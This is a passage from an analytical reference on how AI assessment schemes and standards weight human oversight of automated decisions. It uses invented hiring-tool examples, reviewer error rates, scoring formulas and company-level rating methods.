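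The test results from the employer's reviewers would not affect the score, because a "yes" would earn the same points whether they corrected 52% of the errors or 5%. Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, when it has no operating records. They must also review it on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews where a system handles many cases or is at Level III or IV, and a department could use those reviews to check whether staff override the system in practice.

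The Canadian scheme has one clear advantage over MISSION KI for outsiders, because departments must publish the final results. Readers can therefore see and question the answers that produced the score.

### Schemes without points

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages all its AI. Certification bodies check whether the organisation has suitable policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, and whether it follows them. They look at records as well as documents, which gives them some evidence of operating effectiveness. The organisation selects the controls its risks require from a list in the standard, and must justify leaving out the rest. The accompanying guidance mentions human reviewers with the authority to override the AI as one way to use it responsibly.

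The standard has no scoring system, so human oversight has no numerical weight. If the organisation fails a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity, which good work elsewhere can't cancel. A major nonconformity prevents certification until the organisation has dealt with it. But the organisation has considerable freedom to define its own controls. If the invented employer's control requires a reviewer to confirm every result, its log of 10,000 confirmations is evidence that the control works as written. A good auditor would ask how the employer knows that confirming results reduces errors, but a customer couldn't learn the answer from the certificate.

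A separate document on oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is in preparation. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists the draft, which was open for public comment until February 2026. ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, so it can help a company choose its controls, but it sets no requirements that the company could fail.

Readers of a report from AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit from Singapore, have to judge a company's oversight for themselves. The framework covers 11 principles, including human agency and oversight. Its software can test a model's fairness, robustness and explainability, but for oversight the company answers questions about its processes and cites supporting documents. If the invented employer answered that people review all results, it could cite its policy, and the report would include the answer. AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark or combine the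 answers into a score, so no principle has a weight and strong answers don't offset weak ones. Two customers could reach opposite conclusions about the employer's oversight from the same report.

ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation, writes criteria for independent audits of AI systems. It words each criterion so that an auditor can only answer "compliant" or "non-compliant", and a company must comply with all the criteria that apply to it. Every oversight criterion is therefore a minimum requirement, and a company can't make up for failing one by doing well on others. Binary answers make audits more consistent, because auditors don't have to agree on the difference between a B and a C. But the result depends heavily on the wording. To take two invented criteria, the employer would easily meet a requirement that reviewers have the authority to override the tool, but would fail a requirement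 that they correct at least 60% of planted errors, because they corrected 52%.

### A Swiss scheme with 62 oversight objectives

A certification scheme presented at SAIA 2024, a symposium on AI assessment, shows why the number of requirements is a poor guide to their weight. Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed the scheme with CertX, a Swiss certification company, after analysing 38 standards, laws and other documents, and describe the process in *AI Assessment in Practice*. The scheme consists of objectives and "means of compliance", the processes, documents or technical methods a company uses to show that it meets the objectives.

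| Aspect | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Security | 5 | 17 |
| General | 5 | 14 |
| **Total** | **139** | **260** |

Human oversight accounts for 45% of the objectives but 25% of the means of compliance. Oversight would count most towards the result if the certifier weighted all objectives equally, but reliability would count most if it weighted all means of compliance equally. Forster and colleagues publish no weights and don't say whether a company can make up for a missed objective, so the paper doesn't show how much human oversight counts towards the certificate.

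The difference between the two shares also reflects the available evidence. Reliability has about three means of compliance for each objective, while oversight has about one. The scheme draws on more than 55 metrics for reliability, and its automated tests cover transparency, reliability and security but not oversight. Forster and colleagues say that the lack of established methods and metrics makes aspects that involve people hard to assess. They tested their methods on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites, but report no measurement of how well people oversaw either system.

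Langer and colleagues describe the same problem in compliance testing generally. Assessors can set quality thresholds for documentation, cybersecurity or the accuracy of outputs, but less easily for effective human oversight. Part of the problem is that a certifier can already measure detection, correction and wrongful override rates with a planted-error test, but has no accepted threshold for any of them.

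The scheme classifies oversight by type. In addition to human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, it has a level for AI that only assists people, who remain responsible for every decision, and one for AI that runs without human involvement after the initial setup. The hypothetical employer's arrangement would count as human-in-the-loop even if the reviewers confirmed everything without reading it.

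As under MISSION KI, the company first assesses its own system's risk, but here the certifier verifies the result. This makes it harder for a company to get a less demanding assessment by understating the risk.

### The European draft standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, to support the AI Act. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards institute DIN, outlines the draft. The draft groups oversight measures into reviews after the fact, interventions triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other sections cover overload, the time people have to react, and functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state.

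One short section, on "Testing for automation bias", is closer to evidence of tested performance than anything in the published descriptions of MISSION KI or the Canadian assessment. It shares a page with a section on awareness of the bias, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed test method. An assessor who wants to rely on such a test should find out who took part, how many errors they saw and what result counted as acceptable.

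Who took part matters especially because, according to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The vendor of the invented employer's tool might test its screen with 50 recruiters who have plenty of time. Even an excellent result wouldn't show how the employer's two reviewers perform with 36 seconds per application. The draft also has rules for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the remaining risk. These rules could help here if the provider specifies how much time a reviewer needs.

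The standard is still a draft. DIN published it on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry open until 7 October in which national standards bodies and others can comment. No outcome seems to be public yet. A formal vote normally follows, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) described an exceptional, temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the vote after a positive enquiry. The committee then deals with the comments only in the next version, so if this draft skips the vote, criticism of its section on automation bias may not be addressed until the second edition.

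iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives an idea of the timing. Part 1 of the same series, on logging, entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026 and has a listed publication date of 30 May 2027. If Part 3 takes equally long, it will appear in August 2027, about four months before the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools begin to apply.

Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The draft doesn't yet have this effect. It has no scoring system, which is normal for a standard of this kind. A company either meets a requirement or doesn't, and human oversight isn't weighted against accuracy or cybersecurity.

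### Defra's rule without offsetting

The UK's environment department, Defra, assesses the maturity of an organisation's AI use on 17 dimensions, each with several levels. To reach a level, the organisation must meet all the criteria for that level and every level below it.

The rule is easy to apply to human oversight. Imagine a scale with four levels and one criterion at each. This scale is invented and isn't part of Defra's assessment:

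| Level | Criterion | The invented employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A written policy requires human review | Met |
| 2 | Reviewers have enough time for each case | Not met: 36 seconds, when a careful review takes four minutes |
| 3 | A log records every review | Met |
| 4 | A planted-error test has measured the correction rate | Met |

The employer meets three of the four criteria, so it would score 75% if each counted equally. Under Defra's rule, it is at Level 1 because it fails the criterion for Level 2. Its log and test don't count until it gives the reviewers more time. The order of the criteria therefore matters as much as their content. If time for review were the criterion for Level 4 and the other two moved down a level, the same employer would reach Level 3.

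Defra applies the rule within each dimension and doesn't explain how to combine the 17 results. If an assessor averaged them, a strong result for data security could offset a weak one for human oversight. To prevent this, the assessor would also need to set a minimum for the oversight dimension.

### The schemes side by side

The table shows what each scheme generally relies on to assess human oversight, though a careful assessor may go further. "Documents" includes a company's written answers to questions. "Operating records" show what people did over a period, and "tested performance" means someone measured how reviewers respond to wrong outputs.

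| Scheme | Who assesses | Evidence on human oversight | How it counts | Can strength elsewhere offset weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISSION KI | The company, with optional outside validation | Mainly documents; technical tests where available | Minimum requirement that rises with risk | Not between criteria; possibly within one |
| Canada's assessment | The department, with expert review from Level II | Documents only | Fixed points for each question, total for oversight unpublished; minimum requirement at high risk | Yes, within the mitigation score |
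| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Documents and operating records | Minimum requirement, based on controls the company selects | No |
| AI Verify | The company | Documents only | No weight and no pass mark | Not applicable |
| ForHumanity | An independent auditor | Depends on the criterion | Minimum requirement | No |
| Swiss scheme | A certification body | Mainly documents and descriptions of processes | Unpublished; depth of assessment depends on risk | Unpublished |
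| European draft standard | Depends on how the AI Act applies to the system | Documents, with a section on testing for automation bias | Minimum requirement, linked to risk management | No scoring system |
| Defra's rule | The organisation | Depends on the criterion | Minimum requirement at every level | Not within a dimension |

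## Choosing how much human oversight should count

An assessor who combines several criteria into one score must decide how much human oversight should count toward it. No published scheme settles this, partly because people value oversight for different reasons. Someone who values it because reviewers catch errors should want it to count for less when reviewers catch few. Someone who thinks an employer owes every rejected applicant a human decision may want it to count even if the software makes fewer mistakes without human review.

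### Arguments for a heavy weight

The most common argument is that people catch errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, give the example of software that searches airline passenger records for possible criminals. The software produces only probabilities, so police officers review its results before deciding whom to investigate. Human review can also make up for weaknesses in other criteria. A hiring tool might score well on last year's applications but fail after the employer changes its application form. A reviewer could notice the failure before the next accuracy test.

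A second argument, from Corrêa and colleagues, is that human oversight makes it easier to hold someone liable for an unfair result. An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't compensate anyone, and the threat of having to pay doesn't deter it.

People can also hear an objection. In another of the paper's examples, a teacher talks to a student who keeps doing badly and learns that the student has a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health problem or siblings to care for. The teacher can extend a deadline or arrange support, while a system that applied the same standard to everyone would only record the low marks. A job applicant with a two-year gap in their CV may have a similar explanation that the application form had no room for.

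Finally, Laux lists dignity among the values that people expect oversight to protect. On one understanding of dignity, a company shouldn't make a serious decision about someone unless a person has considered their case. An applicant whom software rejected automatically would then have a complaint even if the rejection was correct.

Only the argument about errors depends on whether review makes the results more accurate:

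| Reason for oversight | Must review reduce errors? | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Yes | Review leaves fewer or less harmful errors than the AI made |
| Accountability | No | A named person has the authority and information to answer for the decision |
| Hearing an objection | No | Someone listens to the person affected and can change the outcome |
| Dignity | No | Someone considered the individual case |

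The last three reasons still mean that reviewers must do more than click. At the invented employer, where reviewers spend an average of 36 seconds on each application, it would be hard to claim that a person had properly considered every applicant. But these reasons support a minimum requirement better than a heavy weight. The tool's excellent cybersecurity doesn't make up for having nobody who will listen to an applicant's objection, and a weighted average would treat it as though it did.

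### Arguments against a heavy weight

Ben Green, the best-known critic of relying on oversight, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He first objects that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice and struggle to judge its accuracy. Laux, who reviews Green's argument, notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on these biases.

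His second objection is that requiring oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can avoid defending a controversial tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, and that person may then take the blame when the tool fails. Giving oversight a heavy weight in a rating could also make a flawed tool seem acceptable, because a company could recover the points it lost for inaccuracy by describing its reviewers.

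A formal overseer may be able to do very little, as happened with England's exam grades in 2020. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes how the exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, which left about 40% of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. An assessor who gave points for having such a group would have rewarded oversight that couldn't protect any student.

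A high score can also mislead the public. According to research that Laux cites, people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. If the oversight doesn't work, that trust can harm them.

### Doubts among financial regulators

In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) considered human oversight of individual generative AI outputs inadequate. They thought overall accountability mattered more, and wanted firms to make someone responsible for the whole process in which they use the technology, as firms did before adopting it. Another version of the article names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, in place of the FSB.

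In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England made a narrower point about AI agents that might trade in financial markets or carry out a request such as "book my holiday". She said that relying on a human in the loop for all of their actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed.

Banks and insurers had told the Bank of England something similar in three discussions in late 2025. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants felt agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. These firms would save money if regulators required fewer human approvals, so their opinion is weaker evidence than the regulators' own.

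None of this is an argument against human oversight in general. In its June draft guidance, the FSB asks financial institutions to assign oversight to people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and to assess whether those people are effective. The law firm Freshfields counts six forms of oversight in the draft, and approving every decision is only one of them. The FSB strengthened the part on agents in its final guidance, published in October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

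The regulators' doubts therefore support a low score for companies that rely on people to approve thousands of agent actions, but not a low weight for oversight itself. The doubts also apply less to the hypothetical employer, which could pay for the roughly 667 hours a year needed to review its 10,000 applications carefully.

### Replies to the critics

Green's evidence describes how people perform on average. The poor results are a good reason to demand evidence before awarding points, but not to assume that every company's reviewers fail, since an assessor can test them. The child-protection hotline workers who noticed wrong risk scores had independent records and experience, and an assessor can check whether a company's reviewers have both.

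Green's second objection is harder to answer, because even excellent reviewers may be overseeing a tool the company should never have bought. He would require an agency to justify the algorithm first, then produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. An assessor can copy this by setting a separate minimum for the tool's accuracy, so that good oversight can't make up for a bad tool.

Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes designing institutions to allow for it. The idea comes from democratic theory. Democracies use elections and courts to guard against people in power who may be incompetent or self-interested, and citizens can trust a government more because these checks exist. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

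At the invented employer, these principles could mean that reviewers give a reason for every result, serve for fixed terms and decide some cases in pairs. They would have no say in how the employer assesses their work. Applicants could appeal a result to someone other than the original reviewer, and the employer would publish how often its reviewers correct the tool's results and how often they make them worse.

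Laux wrote the principles mainly for public institutions and says they wouldn't guarantee risk-free AI. Some also cost money. A second reviewer, for example, doubles the work, and may repeat the first reviewer's mistake if both see the tool's proposal before they read the application. An assessor shouldn't award points for adopting the principles until the company can show that they improve its reviewers' performance.

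Critics and supporters of oversight largely agree that the person held accountable should have real power. The EDPS warns against using a person to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority wants senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, alongside human oversight. The employer in the invented example would provide better accountability by naming the manager who sets the reviewers' hours than by naming the two reviewers.

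### How the scoring rule changes the result

An assessor could count oversight in four main ways:

- A fixed weight gives oversight the same share of the total score for every application.
- A gate sets a minimum for oversight, whatever the scores on other criteria.
- A weight by risk gives oversight a larger share where the AI could do more harm.
- Credit for measured risk reduction depends on how much harm the reviewers prevent.

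Suppose an assessor gives the invented employer's hiring application 80 out of 100 for accuracy, 70 for fairness, 60 for transparency and 80 for security. If the assessor reads only the employer's documents, which by now describe a careful review, oversight gets 90. If the assessor relies on the planted-error test and the reviewers' workload instead, it gets 30. In this example, reviewers who have shown that they remove more errors than they add score at least 50.

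| Rule | Oversight scored from documents (90) | Oversight scored from tests (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 20% | 76 | 64 |
| 40% for oversight, 15% for each other criterion | 79.5 | 55.5 |
| Geometric mean with equal weights | About 75 | About 60 |
| Gate of 50 on oversight | Pass | Fail |

The employer scores 12 points higher on documents than it would on tests when all criteria have equal weight, and 24 points higher when oversight has a 40% weight. An assessor who doubled the weight to show how seriously they took oversight, but still read only documents, would raise the employer's score from 76 to 79.5 without any change in how its reviewers work. Weighting oversight heavily without testing companies' claims therefore rewards them for oversight that exists in name only.

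The weight also influences where companies spend their money. With the 40% weight, an extra 10 points for oversight adds 4 points to the total, while an extra 10 for accuracy adds only 1.5. Rewriting a policy takes a few days and improving a hiring tool may take months, so a sensible manager would rewrite the policy.

Weighting oversight by risk doesn't solve this problem. If the assessor gave oversight a weight of 10% for low-risk applications and 40% for high-risk ones, an unfounded claim would earn 6 points for a low-risk application and 24 for a high-risk one, where the harm could be serious. The FSB similarly weights measures of an AI system's own performance, such as accuracy and robustness, according to how the system is used. That works better because institutions test those measures.

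The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. It penalises uneven results, which is partly why the United Nations adopted it for its Human Development Index in 2010. The penalty here is small, as the tested application's score drops only from 64 to about 60. The geometric mean would work like a gate only if a company scored close to zero on oversight.

A gate completely prevents offsetting, but it is arbitrary near the threshold. A company that scores 49 fails and one that scores 51 passes, although no test could reliably tell them apart. A gate also gives a company no reason to improve once it has passed. If the assessor relies on documents, the employer passes easily with its 90, so good evidence matters as much for a gate as for a weight.

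### Stated weight and actual influence

A criterion's published weight can differ greatly from its influence on the ranking. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and Joint Research Centre, 2008) explains that the weights in an ordinary weighted average determine how much a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. If oversight has a weight of 40% and accuracy 15%, 10 extra points for oversight make up for a loss of almost 27 points for accuracy. A rating body that chose these weights may have meant only that oversight is important, without intending to accept that trade.

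A criterion's influence on the ranking also depends on how much companies' scores on it differ. If every company gets 90 for oversight, the criterion can't change anyone's rank, whatever its weight. When scores on different criteria are uncorrelated, each criterion contributes its squared weight times the variance of its scores to the variance of the total scores.

Imagine a rating with five equally weighted criteria, in which the standard deviation is 10 points for every criterion except oversight:

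| How the rating body scores oversight | Weight | Standard deviation of oversight scores | Oversight's share of the variance in total scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| From documents | 20% | 2 | 1% |
| From documents | 40% | 2 | 7% |
| From tests | 20% | 20 | 50% |

The document scores barely differ between companies because nearly every company has a policy. Doubling oversight's weight hardly raises its share, whereas testing the reviewers raises it from 1% to half at the same weight. The standard deviations are invented, but a rating body can calculate its own from a first round of scores.

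Real criteria are usually correlated, which makes their influence harder to control. *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) compared stated weights with actual influence in six composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. Weights and influence often differed widely, and the correlations often made it impossible to get the intended influence by adjusting the weights. If companies with good transparency documents also tend to have good oversight documents, for example, readers can't tell from a ranking which of the two mattered.

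A rating body should therefore publish each criterion's influence as well as its weight. It should also recalculate the ranking with other reasonable weights. If a company moves from 5th to 30th place when the weight of oversight changes from 20% to 30%, its rank depends more on the rating body's choice of weight than on the company itself.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Credit for measured risk reduction requires a comparison of the results before and after review. Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *h* the reviewers' correction rate and *f* their wrongful override rate. Out of all outputs, reviewers correct a share of e × h and spoil a share of (1 − e) × f. The net benefit of review is the difference:

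e × h − (1 − e) × f

In the planted-error test, *h* was 0.52 and *f* was 0.02. If the invented employer's tool is wrong for 5% of the 10,000 applications, the reviewers correct 260 of its 500 errors and add 190 new ones. That leaves 430 errors, 70 fewer than the tool made.

Now suppose the vendor improves the tool so that it is wrong for only 2% of applications. The same reviewers would correct 104 of its 200 errors but spoil 196 of its 9,800 correct results. The employer would end up with 292 errors, compared with 200 if nobody had reviewed the results. The reviewers are as good at their job as before, but they have fewer errors to correct and more correct results to spoil.

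Review breaks even when e × h equals (1 − e) × f. Solving for *e* gives:

e = f ÷ (h + f) = 0.02 ÷ 0.54 = about 3.7%

If the tool's error rate is above 3.7%, these reviewers reduce the number of errors. Below that, they increase it.

The employer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. When the tool is wrong for 5% of applications, raising the correction rate by 10 percentage points would remove another 50 errors, while lowering the wrongful override rate from 2% to 1% would remove 95. The lower override rate would also reduce the break-even point to 1.9%, so review would still be slightly useful with the better tool. A scheme that counts only the errors reviewers catch would encourage the employer to raise the correction rate instead, even though that removes fewer errors.

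The estimate of 70 fewer errors is very uncertain because the wrongful override rate in the test could be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%. If the correction rate is 52% and the total number of overrides stays at the 450 in the logs, review would remove about 206 errors a year at the lower rate but add about 152 at the higher rate. The employer therefore hasn't shown that its reviewers reduce errors overall, so a score below 50 is reasonable despite a correction rate of more than half.

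### Errors that do unequal harm

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful. A wrong rejection can cost someone a job, while a wrong interview usually wastes a few hours. If A is the average harm of the errors that reviewers correct, and B the average harm of the errors they introduce, the net benefit becomes:

e × h × A − (1 − e) × f × B

Suppose a wrong interview does one unit of harm and a wrong rejection does three. The reviewers correct 260 errors, of which 100 are wrong rejections and 160 are wrong interviews, and this prevents 100 × 3 + 160 = 460 units of harm. They also turn 190 correct results into 150 wrong rejections and 40 wrong interviews, which adds 150 × 3 + 40 = 490 units. The reviewers would therefore reduce the number of errors by 70 but increase the total harm by 30 units.

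The simple count could also understate the value of the employer's reviewers, if they correct the tool's worst mistakes and introduce only minor ones. In the EduPanel study of teaching videos, experts caught larger errors more often than smaller ones.

The ratio of three to one is a judgment, and an employer that pays for interviews may choose a different ratio from an applicant who needs a job. The assessor should publish the ratio and show whether the conclusion changes at two to one or five to one.

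The formulas rest on several assumptions:

- Each result is simply right or wrong, and the assessor can tell which.
- Reviewers perform as well in everyday work as they did in the test.
- Their correction and wrongful override rates stay the same when the tool's error rate changes.
- Changes that reviewers make take effect.

The third assumption is the most doubtful, because when errors are rare, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them and may also override fewer correct results. After a major improvement to the tool, the employer therefore needs to run a new test rather than only update the error rate in the old formula. The calculation also leaves out the time spent on review, which at the invented employer is 100 hours for 70 fewer errors, or almost an hour and a half per error.

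### Reviewing only the riskiest cases

If a tool is very accurate, a company may get better results by reviewing fewer outputs. Suppose the improved tool makes 140 of its 200 errors on the 2,000 applications closest to the cut-off. Its error rate on these is 7%, well above the break-even point. Reviewers who checked only these applications would correct about 73 errors and introduce about 37, leaving 164 errors overall. They would also have three minutes for each application instead of 36 seconds.

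*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated targeted review in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer American households buy food. In this kind of review, experienced staff recheck some of the caseworkers' decisions before the state pays. In the simulation, choosing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI warnings about specific discrepancies.

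The simulation assumes that staff correct 50% of errors in a general check and 80% when a warning shows them where to look. Nobody measured these rates, so the saving is hypothetical. The warnings also can't reveal income that a household never mentioned. But the simulation illustrates why an assessor shouldn't award points for the number of cases reviewed.

The reasons for oversight conflict when review is targeted. Checking 2,000 applications is better than checking 10,000 if only errors matter, but the other 8,000 applicants lose some dignity because no person considers their case. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the decisions about them would also be solely automated. The employer could partly compensate by letting every rejected applicant appeal to a person who can change the result, but the assessor can't use a weight to decide whether that is enough.

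### Paying for results instead of reviewers

SNAP is also a real example of judging an organisation by the errors that remain. As Chohlas-Wood explains, state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases, and the federal government uses their findings to estimate how much money each state over- or underpaid. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more must pay a share of the benefits themselves, starting at 5%. They get no credit for employing reviewers unless the reviewers reduce the error rate.

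This removes the reward for nominal oversight, but some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the cost, which could leave people without food assistance. The error rate also counts a dollar overpaid the same as a dollar underpaid, although an underpaid family may go hungry. An employer judged only by its error rate could similarly stop considering applicants with unusual careers because they are hard to assess.

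Measured results are most useful when someone can establish the right answer afterwards, as auditors can with a benefit payment. In hiring, an employer can measure clear factual errors this way, but an assessor who counted only those errors would miss much of what matters.

### A procedure for setting the weight

The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis. No standard prescribes it, and its numbers are judgements that another assessor could reasonably change.

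1. Treat what the company owes each person as a requirement. For decisions with serious effects, a named manager must answer for the process, and someone must be able to hear an objection and change the result. High scores elsewhere can't replace either.
2. Set the weight according to how severe and how reversible the harm would be, before seeing any scores. The FSB likewise prefers institutions to set performance thresholds before they see an AI system's outputs.

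| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | 5% | 10% |
| Serious harm | 20% | 30% |

3. Limit the oversight score according to the evidence. A company with only documents can get at most 25 out of 100, and one with logs, interviews and observation at most 40. Only a representative test of the reviewers allows a higher score.
4. Compare the harm before and after review. Give 50 or more only if the evidence shows that reviewers remove more harm than they add.
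5. Where the harm would be serious and hard to reverse, also require a score of at least 50.
6. Recalculate the total with a lower and a higher weight, and report the range.

The accuracy score should measure the tool's output without reviewers' corrections. Otherwise, those corrections would count under both accuracy and oversight.

In the third step, weak evidence limits the score but doesn't change the weight. If the assessor reduced the weight instead, companies with poor oversight would benefit from refusing a test. For example, the invented employer gets 64 with equal weights and a tested oversight score of 30, but its other four scores average 72.5 without the oversight criterion. The EDPS supports a similar burden of proof. It recommends presuming that a process is automated if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

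For the invented employer, a wrong rejection is serious and becomes hard to reverse once someone else has the job, so oversight gets a weight of 30% and each other criterion 17.5%. With its tested oversight score of 30, the application gets 59.75 overall. With documents alone, its oversight score would be limited to 25 and its overall score would be 58.25, so agreeing to the test slightly improves its result. A company that expected to score below 25 on the test would still prefer to avoid it, so the assessor should decide who takes one.

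Changing the weight of human oversight to 20% or 40% would move the application's total to 64 or 55.5, but it would still fail because its oversight score is below the minimum of 50. For it to pass, the employer needs to show that its reviewers do more good than harm, which probably means giving them more time and reducing wrongful overrides.

The strongest objection to this procedure is that oversight is only a means. If a company's final decisions are accurate and fair, and people can challenge them, it seems wrong to deduct points because reviewers contributed little. With the improved tool and no reviewers, for example, the employer would make 200 errors instead of 292, yet it would fail under this procedure for having no effective reviewers.

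However, past results only partly predict future ones. A tool that was wrong for 2% of last year's applications may fail badly when the job market or the application form changes, and a company without capable reviewers may notice late. In hiring, the assessor also can't measure most final decisions well enough to rely on them alone. But where independent auditors can check the outcomes, as they do for benefit payments, the objection is largely right. The assessor should then reduce the weight of oversight, waive the minimum of 50, and keep only the requirements that someone answers for the process and that people can have their objections heard.

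## From application scores to a company rating

An investor or a large customer usually wants a rating for a whole company, which may run dozens of AI applications. A good oversight score for one application is weak evidence about the others. To rate the company, an assessor has to find out which applications it runs, choose which ones to audit, and combine the results without hiding a serious weakness.

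### Checking the inventory

The company should start by listing every AI application it uses, including AI features inside software it bought for another purpose. For each one, the assessor needs to know its purpose, how many people it affects, what a wrong output could do to them, and who reviews it.

The assessor should verify this list. City & State (2026) reported that New York's state comptroller criticised New York City's government for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that doesn't show that the list is complete.

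To look for gaps, the assessor can make a second list from invoices, software licences and conversations with staff. Suppose the company lists 36 applications and the assessor independently finds 20, of which 18 are on the company's list. The company has listed 90% of the applications the assessor found, which suggests that it has about 40 in total (36 ÷ 0.9). Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The figure of 40 is probably too low, because a free chatbot that staff use without permission leaves no invoice and is unlikely to be on the company's list either.

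### Sampling by possible harm

The assessor then groups the applications by the harm they could do if oversight failed. A tool that can cause someone to lose a job or be refused a loan belongs in the high-harm group, even if the company says it controls the tool well. The company would benefit from a milder classification, so the assessor should make the final decision.

Suppose the company does have 40 applications and the assessor can afford to audit 15. If the assessor drew the 15 at random, the chance of including all five high-harm applications would be about 0.5%. It is better to audit all of those and take random samples from the other groups:

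| Possible harm | Applications | Audited | Audited applications without effective oversight | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 25 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | **40** | **15** | **4** | **13** |

Four of the 15 audited applications (27%) lack effective oversight. Each low-harm application in the sample represents five in the company, so the estimate for the whole company is 13 of 40 (33%). This estimate is rough because most of it comes from two failures in a sample of five low-harm applications. The result for the high-harm group has no sampling error.

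### Combining the scores

The next example is an invented retailer, separate from the invented employer in the earlier sections. It has three AI applications, and an assessor has scored the human oversight of each:

| Application | People affected in a year | Oversight score |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 10,000 | 45 |
| Credit tool | 40,000 | 70 |
| Customer chatbot | 2,000,000 | 85 |

The retailer's overall score depends on what the reader wants to know:

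| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | About 67 | How good is oversight in the retailer's average application? |
| Mean weighted by people | About 84.5 | How good is oversight for the average person affected? |
| Lowest score | 45 | How poor is oversight where it is weakest? |

The weighted mean depends almost entirely on the chatbot's score, because the chatbot accounts for 98% of the people. If the retailer stopped overseeing its hiring tool and the tool's score fell to 0, the weighted mean would drop only from 84.5 to 84.3.

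An assessor could also weight the applications by harm. The hiring tool would then count as much as the chatbot only if one job application counted as much as 200 chatbot users. That may be reasonable if a bad chat wastes ten minutes and a wrongly rejected applicant loses a job, but nobody can measure the ratio precisely. If each credit decision also counted as much as 200 chatbot users, the mean would be about 68, which looks respectable even though the hiring tool scores below the minimum of 50 proposed earlier for serious, hard-to-reverse harm.

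A company's grade should therefore show the score of its weakest high-harm application. In an average, careful oversight of a chatbot can offset poor oversight of a hiring tool, even though it does nothing for job applicants. Investors also have a reason to care about the weakest application, since regulators and courts usually deal with particular decisions, as in the Dutch fine against Uber.

The lowest score also has a weakness, because measurement error tends to pull it down further when a company has many applications. Suppose every high-harm application deserves a 70, but measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest score would average about 66 at a company with three such applications and about 60 at one with 30. The assessor should therefore retest the weakest application before publishing its score, and report how many high-harm applications the company has.

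For the retailer, the published rating might read "45 (hiring tool, reviewers tested); two high-harm applications, both audited." The two means can follow as extra information. The rating body should also publish how it grouped the applications, how it chose the sample, and whether each score is based on documents, operating records or a test. Without the evidence level, readers can't tell a company with poor reviewers from one that refused a test.

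### What company-level indices measure

An index of thousands of companies can't realistically test the reviewers at each one, so it has to rely mostly on what companies publish. The AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with the UN agency UNESCO, is, by its own description, the largest dataset of this kind. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents results for 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The initiative included more companies from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, favoured large companies within each sector, and let investors nominate others.

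A language model filled in answers from the companies' annual reports, policies and websites, but only where a document stated the answer explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their answers. The method section doesn't include the number of mistakes the analysts found.

| What companies disclose | Share of the 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
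| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| The ability to trace an AI system's ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
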